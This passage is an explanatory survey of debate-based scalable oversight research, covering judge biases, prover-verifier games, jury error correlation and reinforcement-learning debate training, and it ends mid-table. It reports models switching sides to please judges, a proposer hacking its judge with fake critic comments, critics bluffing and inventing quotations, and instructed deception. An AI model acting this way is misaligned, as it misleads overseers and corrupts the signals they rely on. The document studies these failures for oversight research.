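Winning a debate is a poor guide to whether an argument was clear or well supported. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, compared arguments that models made for and against their own opinions. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked four models for their views several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every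 model answered consistently. The models then debated one another, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

All four models were more persuasive, as measured by Elo ratings, when they defended the view they had expressed earlier. Carro and colleagues then showed GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for its own view and one against it, without telling it which was which. But GPT-5-chat usually rated the argument against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more.

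Carro and colleagues suggest a comparison with human liars, who put more effort into their stories and often make them more elaborate, but are unsure whether it applies to AI. The judge's opinions are a simpler explanation. When both debaters spoke at the same time, Haiku chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whichever models were arguing. If Haiku shared the debaters' views, those views would have tended to win even with weaker arguments. Carro and colleagues think the judge's beliefs played a substantial part, but did not measure them.

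The experiment gives developers a reason to be cautious about using persuasiveness to measure how well a model explains things, because part of the score may reflect what the judge thought beforehand. It cannot show whether the judge reached the truth, since the questions had no agreed answers.

Models also changed sides to suit the judge. When the researchers described a judge whose personality conflicted with a model's view, the model often chose to defend the judge's likely position instead. It rarely switched sides without such a description. A critic that did this would be of no use to an overseer, because its decision to agree or disagree would only reflect the judge's existing opinion. Letting a critic choose its side helps only if the critic reports what it found.

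### Training models to be easy to check

A model can become harder to understand as it becomes more accurate. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to solve school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. It got better at the problems, but its solutions became longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

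To prevent this, the researchers trained the model in a prover-verifier game. The prover is a large model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller one that estimates whether they are correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The verifier learns from solutions that the researchers have already marked as correct or incorrect.
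2. The prover receives instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and train it again, so that it learns to recognise the latest tricks.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors assessed its solutions faster and more accurately. Learning to satisfy a small model had also made its solutions easier for people to check. By the end, they were as easy to check as those it wrote before training, and far more were correct. But it was still less accurate than the model rewarded only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

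They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. In early rounds, the prover learned to fool the verifier, and fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. Retraining made the verifier harder to fool, but the contractors did not get significantly better at assessing the solutions. The test with contractors was a pilot with design flaws, so it is weak evidence that rewarding persuasion alone fails to produce clear explanations. The researchers did establish a benefit from rewarding solutions for being both convincing and correct.

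That reward requires known correct answers, which an overseer of very capable AI would often lack. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained to be clear on problems with known answers will stay clear on other problems, but they did not test this. The method also needs a model that can argue convincingly for wrong answers, because the verifier learns from the sneaky prover's attempts to fool it. A developer who removed that ability from every model would lose this training data, though developers never have to release the sneaky prover.

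### Separating the answer from its explanation

Later work on prover-verifier games suggests that one model can find the answer and another can explain it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the earlier legibility tax at about 20 percentage points, since the model trained to be checkable reached 60% accuracy and the one trained only to be correct reached 80%. They tried to avoid this loss by training one model to solve problems and another, a "translator", to rewrite the solutions so that a weaker model could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer.

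On a test of 1,024 school maths problems, the solver was 57.0% accurate and the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate. In a version of the earlier method, a single model trained to do both jobs scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this model could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain some of the gap. They also used small, old models. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but did not test whether people found them easier to check.

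If the approach works for people too, a developer might not need one model that both finds flaws and presents them well. But when the solver is wrong, the translator has to argue for the wrong answer, and the overseer depends on the verifier to reject it.

### Making the verdict depend on checks

Another way to reduce the role of persuasion is to stop asking judges how convincing they find an argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a protocol in which a person questions a single model and accepts its claim only after enough checks have passed. The person rejects the claim if any check fails. Explanations can help the person decide what to check next, but they don't count as evidence.

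Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets 1,000 requirements, but it breaks 100 of them. Checking one requirement at random has a one-in-ten chance of exposing the false claim. The chance that 30 random checks miss every error is about 4%, however eloquently the model defends its schedule. If the schedule breaks only one requirement, though, 30 checks will nearly always miss it.

Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but because reviewers make mistakes, especially when tired, it also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. The model still needs to explain its work clearly enough for someone to carry out each check. The protocol does not reward rhetoric, but it applies only to claims for which somebody can design checks with a known chance of catching an error.

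### What nobody has separated from rhetoric

The case for fault-finding is the strongest. Elasky and colleagues' debates helped only where the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors. When the correct side lost in the earlier story debates, the most common reason was that it used the evidence poorly. Experiments by Kirchner and colleagues also support clear explanation, but they used solutions to school maths problems. We don't know whether training for clear explanation would also help people follow a critic's objections to a long piece of research.

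None of these experiments measures the effect of rhetoric on its own. Elasky and colleagues did not vary how persuasively their critics wrote, and a model that is better at finding flaws may also be better at getting a judge to listen. Researchers could separate the two by giving judges the same objections, some true and some false, in both plain and more forceful language. The forceful language would be useful to oversight if it led judges to accept more of the true objections without accepting as many more of the false ones. It might do so for tired or inattentive judges, like the contractors who had 45 seconds per solution. If it raised acceptance of both equally, it would make the critic more persuasive without making the judge any better at telling which objections are true.

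## Can a debater win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses?

A debater can win over a judge with jargon, bad logic or length, without giving a better reason to agree. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether such tactics work on people. They rewrote one side of a debate to include a tactic, left the other side unchanged, and measured how much the verdicts shifted.

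### Sixty-eight debates about four mysteries

Researchers at Brown University used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent person whom readers of a mystery website had found especially suspicious. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The culprit is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels left marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is Colonel Barrow, who wore a baggy suit with large pockets. The judges read only the debate, not the story.

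Each side spoke three times. The debaters first presented facts that favoured their side, then made their accusations, and finally gave rebuttals. They could interpret the facts differently but not invent new ones. The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four manipulations:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to the facts from its opening speech, because people tend to give too much weight to what they hear first.
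- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on one of seven errors in reasoning, such as treating two explanations as the only possible ones.
- **Jargon:** the debater uses legal or technical language that adds nothing to the argument.
- **Verbosity:** the debater speaks at greater length and adds an extra supporting reason.

The researchers gave each manipulation to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others, with two versions of each. Adding one unaltered debate per story makes

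$$4 \times (1 + 4 \times 2 \times 2) = 68 \text{ debates.}$$

The researchers used the manipulations on both sides, which let them separate the effect of a tactic from the effect of being right. The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

### How far the verdicts moved

On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. Liu and colleagues define this shift as

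$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 - p_2),$$

where $p_1$ is the estimated probability that a judge picks the first speaker when the first speaker uses a manipulation, and $p_2$ is the same probability when the second speaker uses one. The estimates were 69.3% and 52.0%. The percentages of judges who actually picked the first speaker were similar.

| Who used a manipulation | Number of judges | Judges who picked the first speaker |
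|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The unaltered debates don't fit the 8.6-point estimate neatly. If manipulation helped both speakers about equally, the figure for unaltered debates should lie between the other two, but it is the highest of the three. In the raw figures, manipulation gained the second speaker 21 points and the first speaker nothing. This difference may be partly chance, because the unaltered debates had only 72 judges. The estimate averages over the two positions, so a particular debater who used one of these tactics might gain much more, or nothing.

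The estimates for individual manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, each based on only 72 to 76 judges. None was statistically significant on its own, and the study found no evidence that they differed from one another. The verbose debater also had an extra reason to offer, so part of the verbosity estimate may come from added content rather than length.

The published counts also show that judges named the culprit only about 51% of the time, close to chance, in both the unaltered debates (37 of 72) and the manipulated ones (153 of 297). Manipulation didn't lower overall accuracy because the researchers assigned it to the true side as often as to the false side. If only dishonest debaters used these tactics, the same shift would make judges less accurate.

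The true side had no advantage in these debates even before anyone manipulated the judge. Rhetoric probably matters most when the evidence leaves a judge undecided. The effect might therefore be smaller in debates like those run by Khan and colleagues, where a verified quotation could often settle the question.

### Did the first speaker have an advantage?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but the true side always spoke first in debates about two of the stories and always second in debates about the other two, so their design can't separate the effect of order from that of the stories. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the first pair of stories and 51% and 29% on the second. The second pair may have had more convincing innocent suspects.

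Researchers can find out whether the order of the arguments affects a judge by showing the judge the same debates in both orders. When they did this with model judges, the order strongly affected some of the smaller models. People may well have the same weakness, but this experiment is poor evidence that they do.

### Nobody answered the manipulation

Irving and colleagues expected each debater to expose the other's tricks, but in Liu and colleagues' study, no opponent could point out that an argument was circular or that a technical term meant nothing. The researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and reused the opponent's speeches from the unaltered debate. Even the rebuttals responded to an outline of the other side's case rather than to its actual words.

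The experiment therefore measures how much these tactics sway judges when nobody objects to them. A good reply might cancel most of the effect, or judges might remember the impressive language and forget the reply. A follow-up study could test this by letting the opponent read the manipulated speech before answering it.

The researchers also selected manipulations that worked on language models. Six models judged every debate, and the researchers replaced any manipulated version unless at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The results may therefore overstate what a debater would gain from using jargon or fallacies without selection. But training a debater would also select for whatever worked on the judge, so the selection makes the experiment a more realistic test of debate as an oversight method.

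Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tactics to use, so they did not test whether debaters would discover such tactics in training.

### Steering towards a blind spot

A debater who knows the judge's weaknesses may not need jargon. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, argued that debaters can exploit a judge who makes systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots.

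A judge's systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because they recur whenever the same kind of question comes up, so a debater can exploit them. A tired judge who occasionally misreads a sentence will sometimes favour the wrong side, but neither debater can plan around it. Suppose instead that a judge answers 95% of questions correctly but always gets probabilities about rare events wrong. Debate reduces a large dispute to one small question, and the debaters influence which one. If the dishonest debater can make the outcome depend on the probability of a rare event, the judge's 95% accuracy offers no protection.

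*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Debate training similarly makes arguments with obvious flaws rarer, because they lose, and makes arguments with flaws the judge can't see more common, because they win. The judge's average accuracy on ordinary questions may therefore be a poor predictor of how the judge will do against a trained debater.

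A judge's blind spots complicate the case for limiting persuasion. A dishonest debater can exploit them, but an honest debater has to convince the judge to distrust a strong intuition, which may take considerable skill in explanation. If the judge can't see the error even when it is explained well, that skill won't help, and the protocol has to allow for the judge being wrong.

### When a jury helps

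Voudouris proposes a partial remedy called debate-by-jury, in which several people judge each debate. Juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but combining verdicts can make the judgment worse if the jurors share a bias.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the first part of this claim. Suppose each of $K$ judges is wrong with probability $e$, and the average correlation between any two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the panel's error is then proportional to

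$$\frac{e(1-e)}{K}\,\bigl[1+(K-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Averaging the scores of nine judges cuts the variance to a ninth of a single judge's if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to five-ninths if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring it below half. If the judges always make the same mistakes, adding more of them doesn't reduce the variance at all.

A jury can do harm when its members share a bias. If eleven jurors vote independently and each is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question, their majority will be right about 75% of the time. But on a question that exploits a common bias, so that each juror is wrong 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 75% of the time. A debater who can choose between these questions will therefore do better against the jury than against a single juror.

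Model juries seem particularly likely to share errors. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* was 89.61% accurate, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. Letting judges talk before they decide may make the problem worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that agents with a dominant tone or a more structured style can sway the others towards a plausible but false conclusion.

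Shared beliefs can have a similar effect even without discussion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes an experiment in which researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false general belief about a topic. Debates moved each group further towards its starting belief. On questions related to the one debated, accuracy rose by 7.6 points in the group with the true belief and fell by 9.1 points in the group with the false one. If a jury had been drawn entirely from the second group, its members would have become less accurate together.

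Majority voting among people improved accuracy in that study, but nobody had designed the debates to exploit a bias that the judges shared. A jury chosen for its variety might resist such a debate better, provided that its members don't all share the bias. People with different politics or professions may still all be impressed by jargon.

Another idea is to give confident jurors more weight. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists this as an open question, along with whether pooling judgements or discussing them first would improve training. Liu and colleagues found that judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and that more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the manipulated side. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in the study of unfamiliar science, so it may be useful only when nobody is trying to create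 it artificially.

### Allowing for errors nobody can locate

Geoffrey Irving, who led the original debate paper and now works at UK AISI, has suggested changing the protocol rather than the judge. The proposal by Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts from the assumption that people get most questions right but nobody knows which ones they get wrong. If $\mu$ describes how often each question $x$ comes up, the assumption is that

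$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[\text{people are wrong about } x] \le \varepsilon$$

for some small number $\varepsilon$.

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob can now also mark up to a share $\varepsilon$ of all questions and replace the human answer to any marked question with whatever answer he likes.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so Bob can overrule people on 100 of them. If Alice's case depends on a single human judgement, he overrules it and wins. If it depends on a majority of 1,000 judgements, 700 of which favour her, he can reverse only 100, which leaves her with 600, still a majority. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that would survive any set of errors of this size.

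This blocks the strategy Voudouris describes. When Alice steers towards a human blind spot, an honest Bob can correct the answers there, and he has enough corrections for every real mistake as long as the assumption holds. A dishonest Bob can use his corrections to overrule correct answers, so the protocol will reject some of Alice's true claims. Like prover-estimator debate, it favours arguments that don't depend on any one judgement.

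The proposal's main difficulty is deciding which questions the share $\varepsilon$ refers to. It could refer to the mix of questions people normally meet, on which they might well be right 99% of the time. But trained debaters may bring judges very different questions, all of which could fall within the 1% that people get wrong. People could then satisfy the assumption and still give wrong answers throughout a debate. Alternatively, $\varepsilon$ could refer to the mix of questions that arises in debates. Developers can observe that mix after training, but they have less reason to believe that people answer those questions well.

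The rule is also hard to carry out, because Bob can't list every question he would overrule. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. The debaters can ask Cliff whether he would reject a particular question, and developers can test him on a random sample to check that he doesn't reject too many. They reset him after each question so that he can't adapt his answers. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal before knowing where the debate would go, and Irving isn't sure how to fix this.

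In the comments on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ on questions whose true answers nobody knows. Irving suggested two methods. Developers could sometimes pay larger and more expert teams for more accurate answers, then compare those with ordinary judgements. Alternatively, they could increase $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making useful progress, then reduce it a little. The second method bases $\varepsilon$ on how much caution still allows useful progress rather than on how often people are wrong, and Irving admits that it "isn't amazing".

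Wei Dai also suggested that a real dispute might involve only a tiny fraction of the questions people could face, whereas Alice's argument in the example above used a tenth of them. Bob could then overrule every judgement relevant to the dispute, and Alice would lose even with a true statement and a sound argument, unless she could prove the statement without relying on human judgement. Irving's reply dealt only with how to set $\varepsilon$. Dai's objection is weaker if the developer counts only questions that arise in debates, but that brings back the problem of knowing how reliable people are on those questions.

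Irving's proposal is still an outline, and it works only if people answer nearly every question correctly. Judges in the detective debates answered correctly about half of the time. A workable version would have to break a case like the missing necklace into much smaller questions that people rarely get wrong.

### Would a checklist help?

Developers could also try to make the judge harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing from the courts, where researchers have recommended checklists to make judges rely less on intuition. A debate judge might have to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections separately before choosing a winner.

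Liu and colleagues report that such measures have made different judges' decisions more consistent. This is useful if the inconsistency came from carelessness, but consistent judges can all be wrong. A checklist that leaves a shared bias in place while removing other differences between judges could even make a jury less useful.

Debaters who used deliberate fallacies still passed the study's own quality check, which is another reason for caution. A language model scored both sides of each debate on clarity, organisation, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct, and the researchers kept only debates in which each side scored at least 27 out of 30. These debaters passed even though the rubric explicitly covered logic, which shows that an argument can score well on a sensible list of criteria and still contain a fallacy. The study doesn't show how often the rubric detected fallacies,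 because the researchers replaced debates that failed.

### Directing the judge to the evidence

Participants who based their verdicts mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else who gave an explanation. Relying on physical evidence may not be a general remedy, though, because most of the difference comes from the necklace story, where 85% of those who relied on physical evidence, such as the heel marks, were right, against 25% of the others. In the story of a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence were right somewhat less often than the rest (63% against 76%). Hardly anyone cited it in the other two stories.

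Relying on physical evidence didn't protect people from manipulation either. In manipulated debates, 69% of those who relied on it chose the manipulated side, compared with 62% of all participants who explained their reasoning. A debater can apply rhetoric to physical evidence as easily as to anything else. For example, one debater used verbosity to argue against the colonel, and a participant favoured that case because the colonel's large pockets gave him "a better opportunity" than the marks in the carpet suggested.

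People may still be misled when they can look for outside evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. All of them could research the answers online, and half also received research guidance from the model. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong.

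These participants assessed one model's answer without hearing an opponent, so the result is a warning about fact-checking alone, not about debate. An opponent might help by telling the judge what to look for. In the larger Qwen pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested on programming problems, the critic's opening changed what the judge checked, and the judge took fewer shortcuts.

### Pointing out the tactic

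Telling the judge about the manipulation is the remedy closest to Irving and colleagues' original hope. After giving their verdicts, Liu and colleagues' participants said which side had seemed more biased. Those who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

This may mean that people discount a tactic once they notice it. But people also tend to find fault with the side they have just rejected. Someone who rejected a side for an unrelated reason and then called it biased would count as having spotted the manipulation. So some of the 15-point difference could arise even if nobody noticed the manipulation before deciding. Warning a randomly chosen group of judges in advance would separate the two explanations.

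Few people noticed the tactics. Only 30% identified the manipulated side, and 11% named the right type of manipulation. Nearly as many participants reported bias in unaltered debates (49%) as in manipulated ones (55%). People who said they were familiar with a particular bias were just as likely as everyone else to choose the side exploiting it.

Even judges who identified the manipulated side were no better at finding the culprit, at 52% against 51% for the others. We would expect this when the true side uses manipulation as often as the false side. A judge who rejects arguments because they contain jargon will sometimes reject a true one. Warnings would improve accuracy only if dishonest debaters used these tactics more than honest ones, or if the warnings helped judges assess the underlying argument.

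*Can we trust the judge?*, an essay on an online forum, proposes training a third model on psychology experiments to flag claims likely to exploit a human bias. The protocol would then hide those claims from the judge or show them with a warning. Nobody has tested the idea, and its author acknowledges that the model might flag harmless claims or miss subtle manipulation. Hiding a claim is riskier than adding a warning, because the judge might never see an honest debater's decisive point if it was poorly worded. The protocol could instead ask the debater to restate a flagged claim in plain language, which would remove the jargon and still give the judge a reason to assess.

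## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use on the judge. A debater trained to win gets no such instructions, but it may learn tricks that no researcher thought of.

Khan and colleagues selected among a model's arguments without changing the model. Suppose one argument in a thousand contains a trick that always fools the judge. If a debater picks the best of 16 arguments, the trick will appear in at least one of them less than 2% of the time, and winning with it won't make the debater more likely to write it for the next question. Reinforcement learning makes the trick a little more common each time it wins, so the model may end up using it on every question.

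Khan and colleagues measured success by whether the judge picked the right answer, whereas debate training succeeds if the model's opening answers become more accurate. Even a judge who makes many mistakes can help improve those answers, as long as correct ones earn more reward on average than wrong ones.

### Early training runs

In a 2023 progress update from Anthropic, Radhakrishnan described an early attempt to train models to win debates. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a story the judge couldn't see. Neither copy read the other's argument, and each earned reward when the judge preferred its own. Training made the debaters more persuasive. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but the researchers were also training the judge on the correct answers. They found no strong link between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy.

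*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first gain from training the debaters alone. The debater was a small model, Llama 3 8B, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained to imitate human verdicts. At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches. The researchers continued the debate from both, then trained the debater to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. Consultants also became more persuasive with training, but their judge became no more accurate.

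The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start of training. The consultants became repetitive, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. The debaters' win rates under a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what impressed the original judge.

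Most of debate's advantage over consultancy in the experiment came from hearing a case for each answer rather than from rebuttal. The judge was 68% accurate with a single consultant. Averaging its verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer, gave 72%, and showing it both consultants' speeches together gave 75%. Debate gave 77%. The judge was just as accurate when debates had only opening statements as when they had a second round.

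### A model that argues with itself about mathematics

In both experiments, the researchers told the debaters which answer to defend, so the results couldn't show whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses for itself. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in a competition for strong American high-school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The larger model started slightly below this level but soon overtook it.

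A training step worked as follows:

1. The model acted as proposer and wrote a solution. Its instructions warned that an opponent would look for errors.
2. The same model, with different instructions, acted as critic and wrote a short critique of the solution. Both players could reason privately first.
3. The judge voted on whether the final answer was correct, and the two players shared the reward according to the votes.
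4. The training algorithm updated the model, using about half of the examples to improve its solutions and half to improve its critiques.

The two roles shared one set of weights, the numbers in a network that training adjusts. Sharing halved the memory that separate models would have needed, but learning one role may interfere with learning the other.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with two other ways of training the proposer. In one, the judge assessed its solutions without a critic. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, to show roughly how well the model could do with a perfect reward. The debate runs used the answer key only to measure the results.

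### Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge

When the proposer faced the judge alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to win by exploiting the judge's errors, a form of reward hacking called judge hacking.

The proposer's most common trick was to add comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this, and by 60% almost all did. It also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

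In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is finished by lunchtime, and the proposer had to count the possible typing orders after lunch. It assumed that letter 9 would always come first and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. The judge approved the proposer's solution, which included the comment "Bob can't find flaws" although no critic named Bob had read it.

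These habits carried over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the data, the gap between rewards on training problems and unseen ones widened greatly for the model that learned from the answer key, but much less for the one that learned from the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge may make the same exploitable errors on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

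### What the critic changed

To track how reliable the judge was, Kenton and colleagues measured the correlation between its verdicts and the truth:

$$\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(d+b)(d+c)}}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, $b$ the wrong ones it approves, $c$ the correct ones it rejects and $d$ the wrong ones it rejects. A score of 1 means the judge is always right, and 0 means its verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge approves all 70 and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge is 80% accurate but scores only 0.51, because it missed most of the errors.

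This score fell steadily when the proposer had no opponent. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of declining. The highest accuracy on unseen problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that debate recovered about 45% of the gap:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45.$$

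The 45% is a share of a small gap, since debate improved peak accuracy by only about two percentage points. It also depends on a single training run with the answer key, and if another such run had peaked one point higher or lower, debate would have recovered 37% or 57% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

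They give more weight to the fact that accuracy stayed high. A developer with an answer key can stop training when the model's performance peaks. But debate is meant for cases where there is no answer key, so the developer sees only that the reward is rising and may keep training long after the model has started getting worse.

Some of that stability might come from slower learning. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, so each update changed the model less, and only half of the training went into the proposer's solutions. Slower learning could delay judge hacking even without a critic, but it would explain less well why the late solutions differed in kind from those of the proposer trained alone. In the debate runs, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that problems were flawed, but it did not show the same hacking behaviours.

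The runs also give some evidence on Irving and colleagues' worry that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from different points in training against each other and saw no clear cycles. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and the proposer after about 40%.

### The critic learned to hack the judge too

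These results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favor longer arguments. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. If a critic can defeat every solution, correct answers earn no more reward than wrong ones, so training no longer steers the proposer toward correct answers.

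Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. This is partly because the critic moves second and can adapt its attack to the solution, whereas the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. The word limits, all 150 words or fewer, prevented the collapse and gave similar peak accuracy, but they reduced clarity somewhat.

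A short critique could still be very effective. In one debate, the proposer worked out a lower limit for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic used fewer than 100 words to identify this assumption as the decisive error. The judge checked the claim, agreed, and rejected the solution.

Other critiques were less useful. Kenton and colleagues found that the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that a solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. It also complained about supposed ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. The critic often conceded early in training that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to act as an honest broker.

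The team accepts that the critic may lie. It compares the critic to a defence attorney, who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. It also points out that developers will discard the critiques after training. On this view, a dishonest critic does no harm as long as the proposer's answers improve.

But a single model plays both roles, so the developer will deploy the same model that learns to bluff. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will prevent bad behaviour in training from spreading. They worry, for example, that a coding agent rewarded for tampering with tests might learn more generally that the ends justify the means. Rewarding a critic for bluffing could plausibly have a similar effect. The experiments didn't test this, and the team leaves the effects of debate training on deception to future research.

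### A weaker judge and a second chance to reply

The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, rather than examining the mathematics, and the judge was easily swayed.

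Letting the proposer reply made this judge's verdicts more reliable and the solutions more accurate. Accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with a critic and no reply. These improvements came even though the replies were also full of bold type, capitals and accusations, and neither side argued as the researchers had hoped.

A reply gave no such advantage with the ordinary judge, because that judge's verdicts were already stable. This is some evidence that longer debates help most when the judge is least capable on its own, although bluffing is also more likely to work on a judge that weak.

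### Knowing the answer and getting it across

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train only the critic, keeping the proposer, the model that wrote the solutions, fixed. They rewarded one version of the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded another for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, which meant supporting the proposer when it was right and refuting it when it was wrong. This version improved slowly.

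The test somewhat supports the argument from debate, since learning to recognise wrong solutions was much easier than learning to convince the judge. The researchers don't know why the judge was so hard to convince. Its votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or it may have tended to stick to its first impression. In that second case, a clearer explanation might not have helped either.

It is also worrying that, in the early runs, a critic with unlimited space quickly learned to turn the judge against almost every solution, while a critic rewarded only for correct verdicts improved slowly. With this judge, winning by writing more was apparently easier to learn than convincing it of the truth.

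### Instructions to give wrong answers

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the proposer to deceive the judge by solving the problem privately, hiding a subtle mistake in the written solution and arriving at a wrong answer. At first it complied, sometimes so clumsily that it revealed the plan. As training continued, it began ignoring the instructions and solving the problems correctly. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a proposer with ordinary instructions.

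This also happened without a critic, so debate alone can't explain it. Correct solutions probably earned more reward than deceptive ones, so training pushed the model toward correct solutions whatever its instructions said. Debate did give higher peak accuracy than training without a critic, and it kept the judge more reliable.

The critic was harder to correct. With the weaker judge, the researchers told both players to mislead. The proposer again learned to solve the problems, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept accepting them. Training removed dishonesty only where honesty earned more reward. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with ordinary instructions.

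Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model can drop an instruction as soon as ignoring it brings more reward. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might keep deceiving, or might give correct answers during debate training to avoid being changed.

### Two experiments with different critics

Two other experiments from 2026 tested critics under different conditions. One, reported on an online forum, also trained a proposer and a critic by reinforcement learning. In the other, the research group Arcadia Alignment used selection as a substitute for training because it takes fewer resources.

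| | Kenton and colleagues | Forum experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selecting the best outputs |
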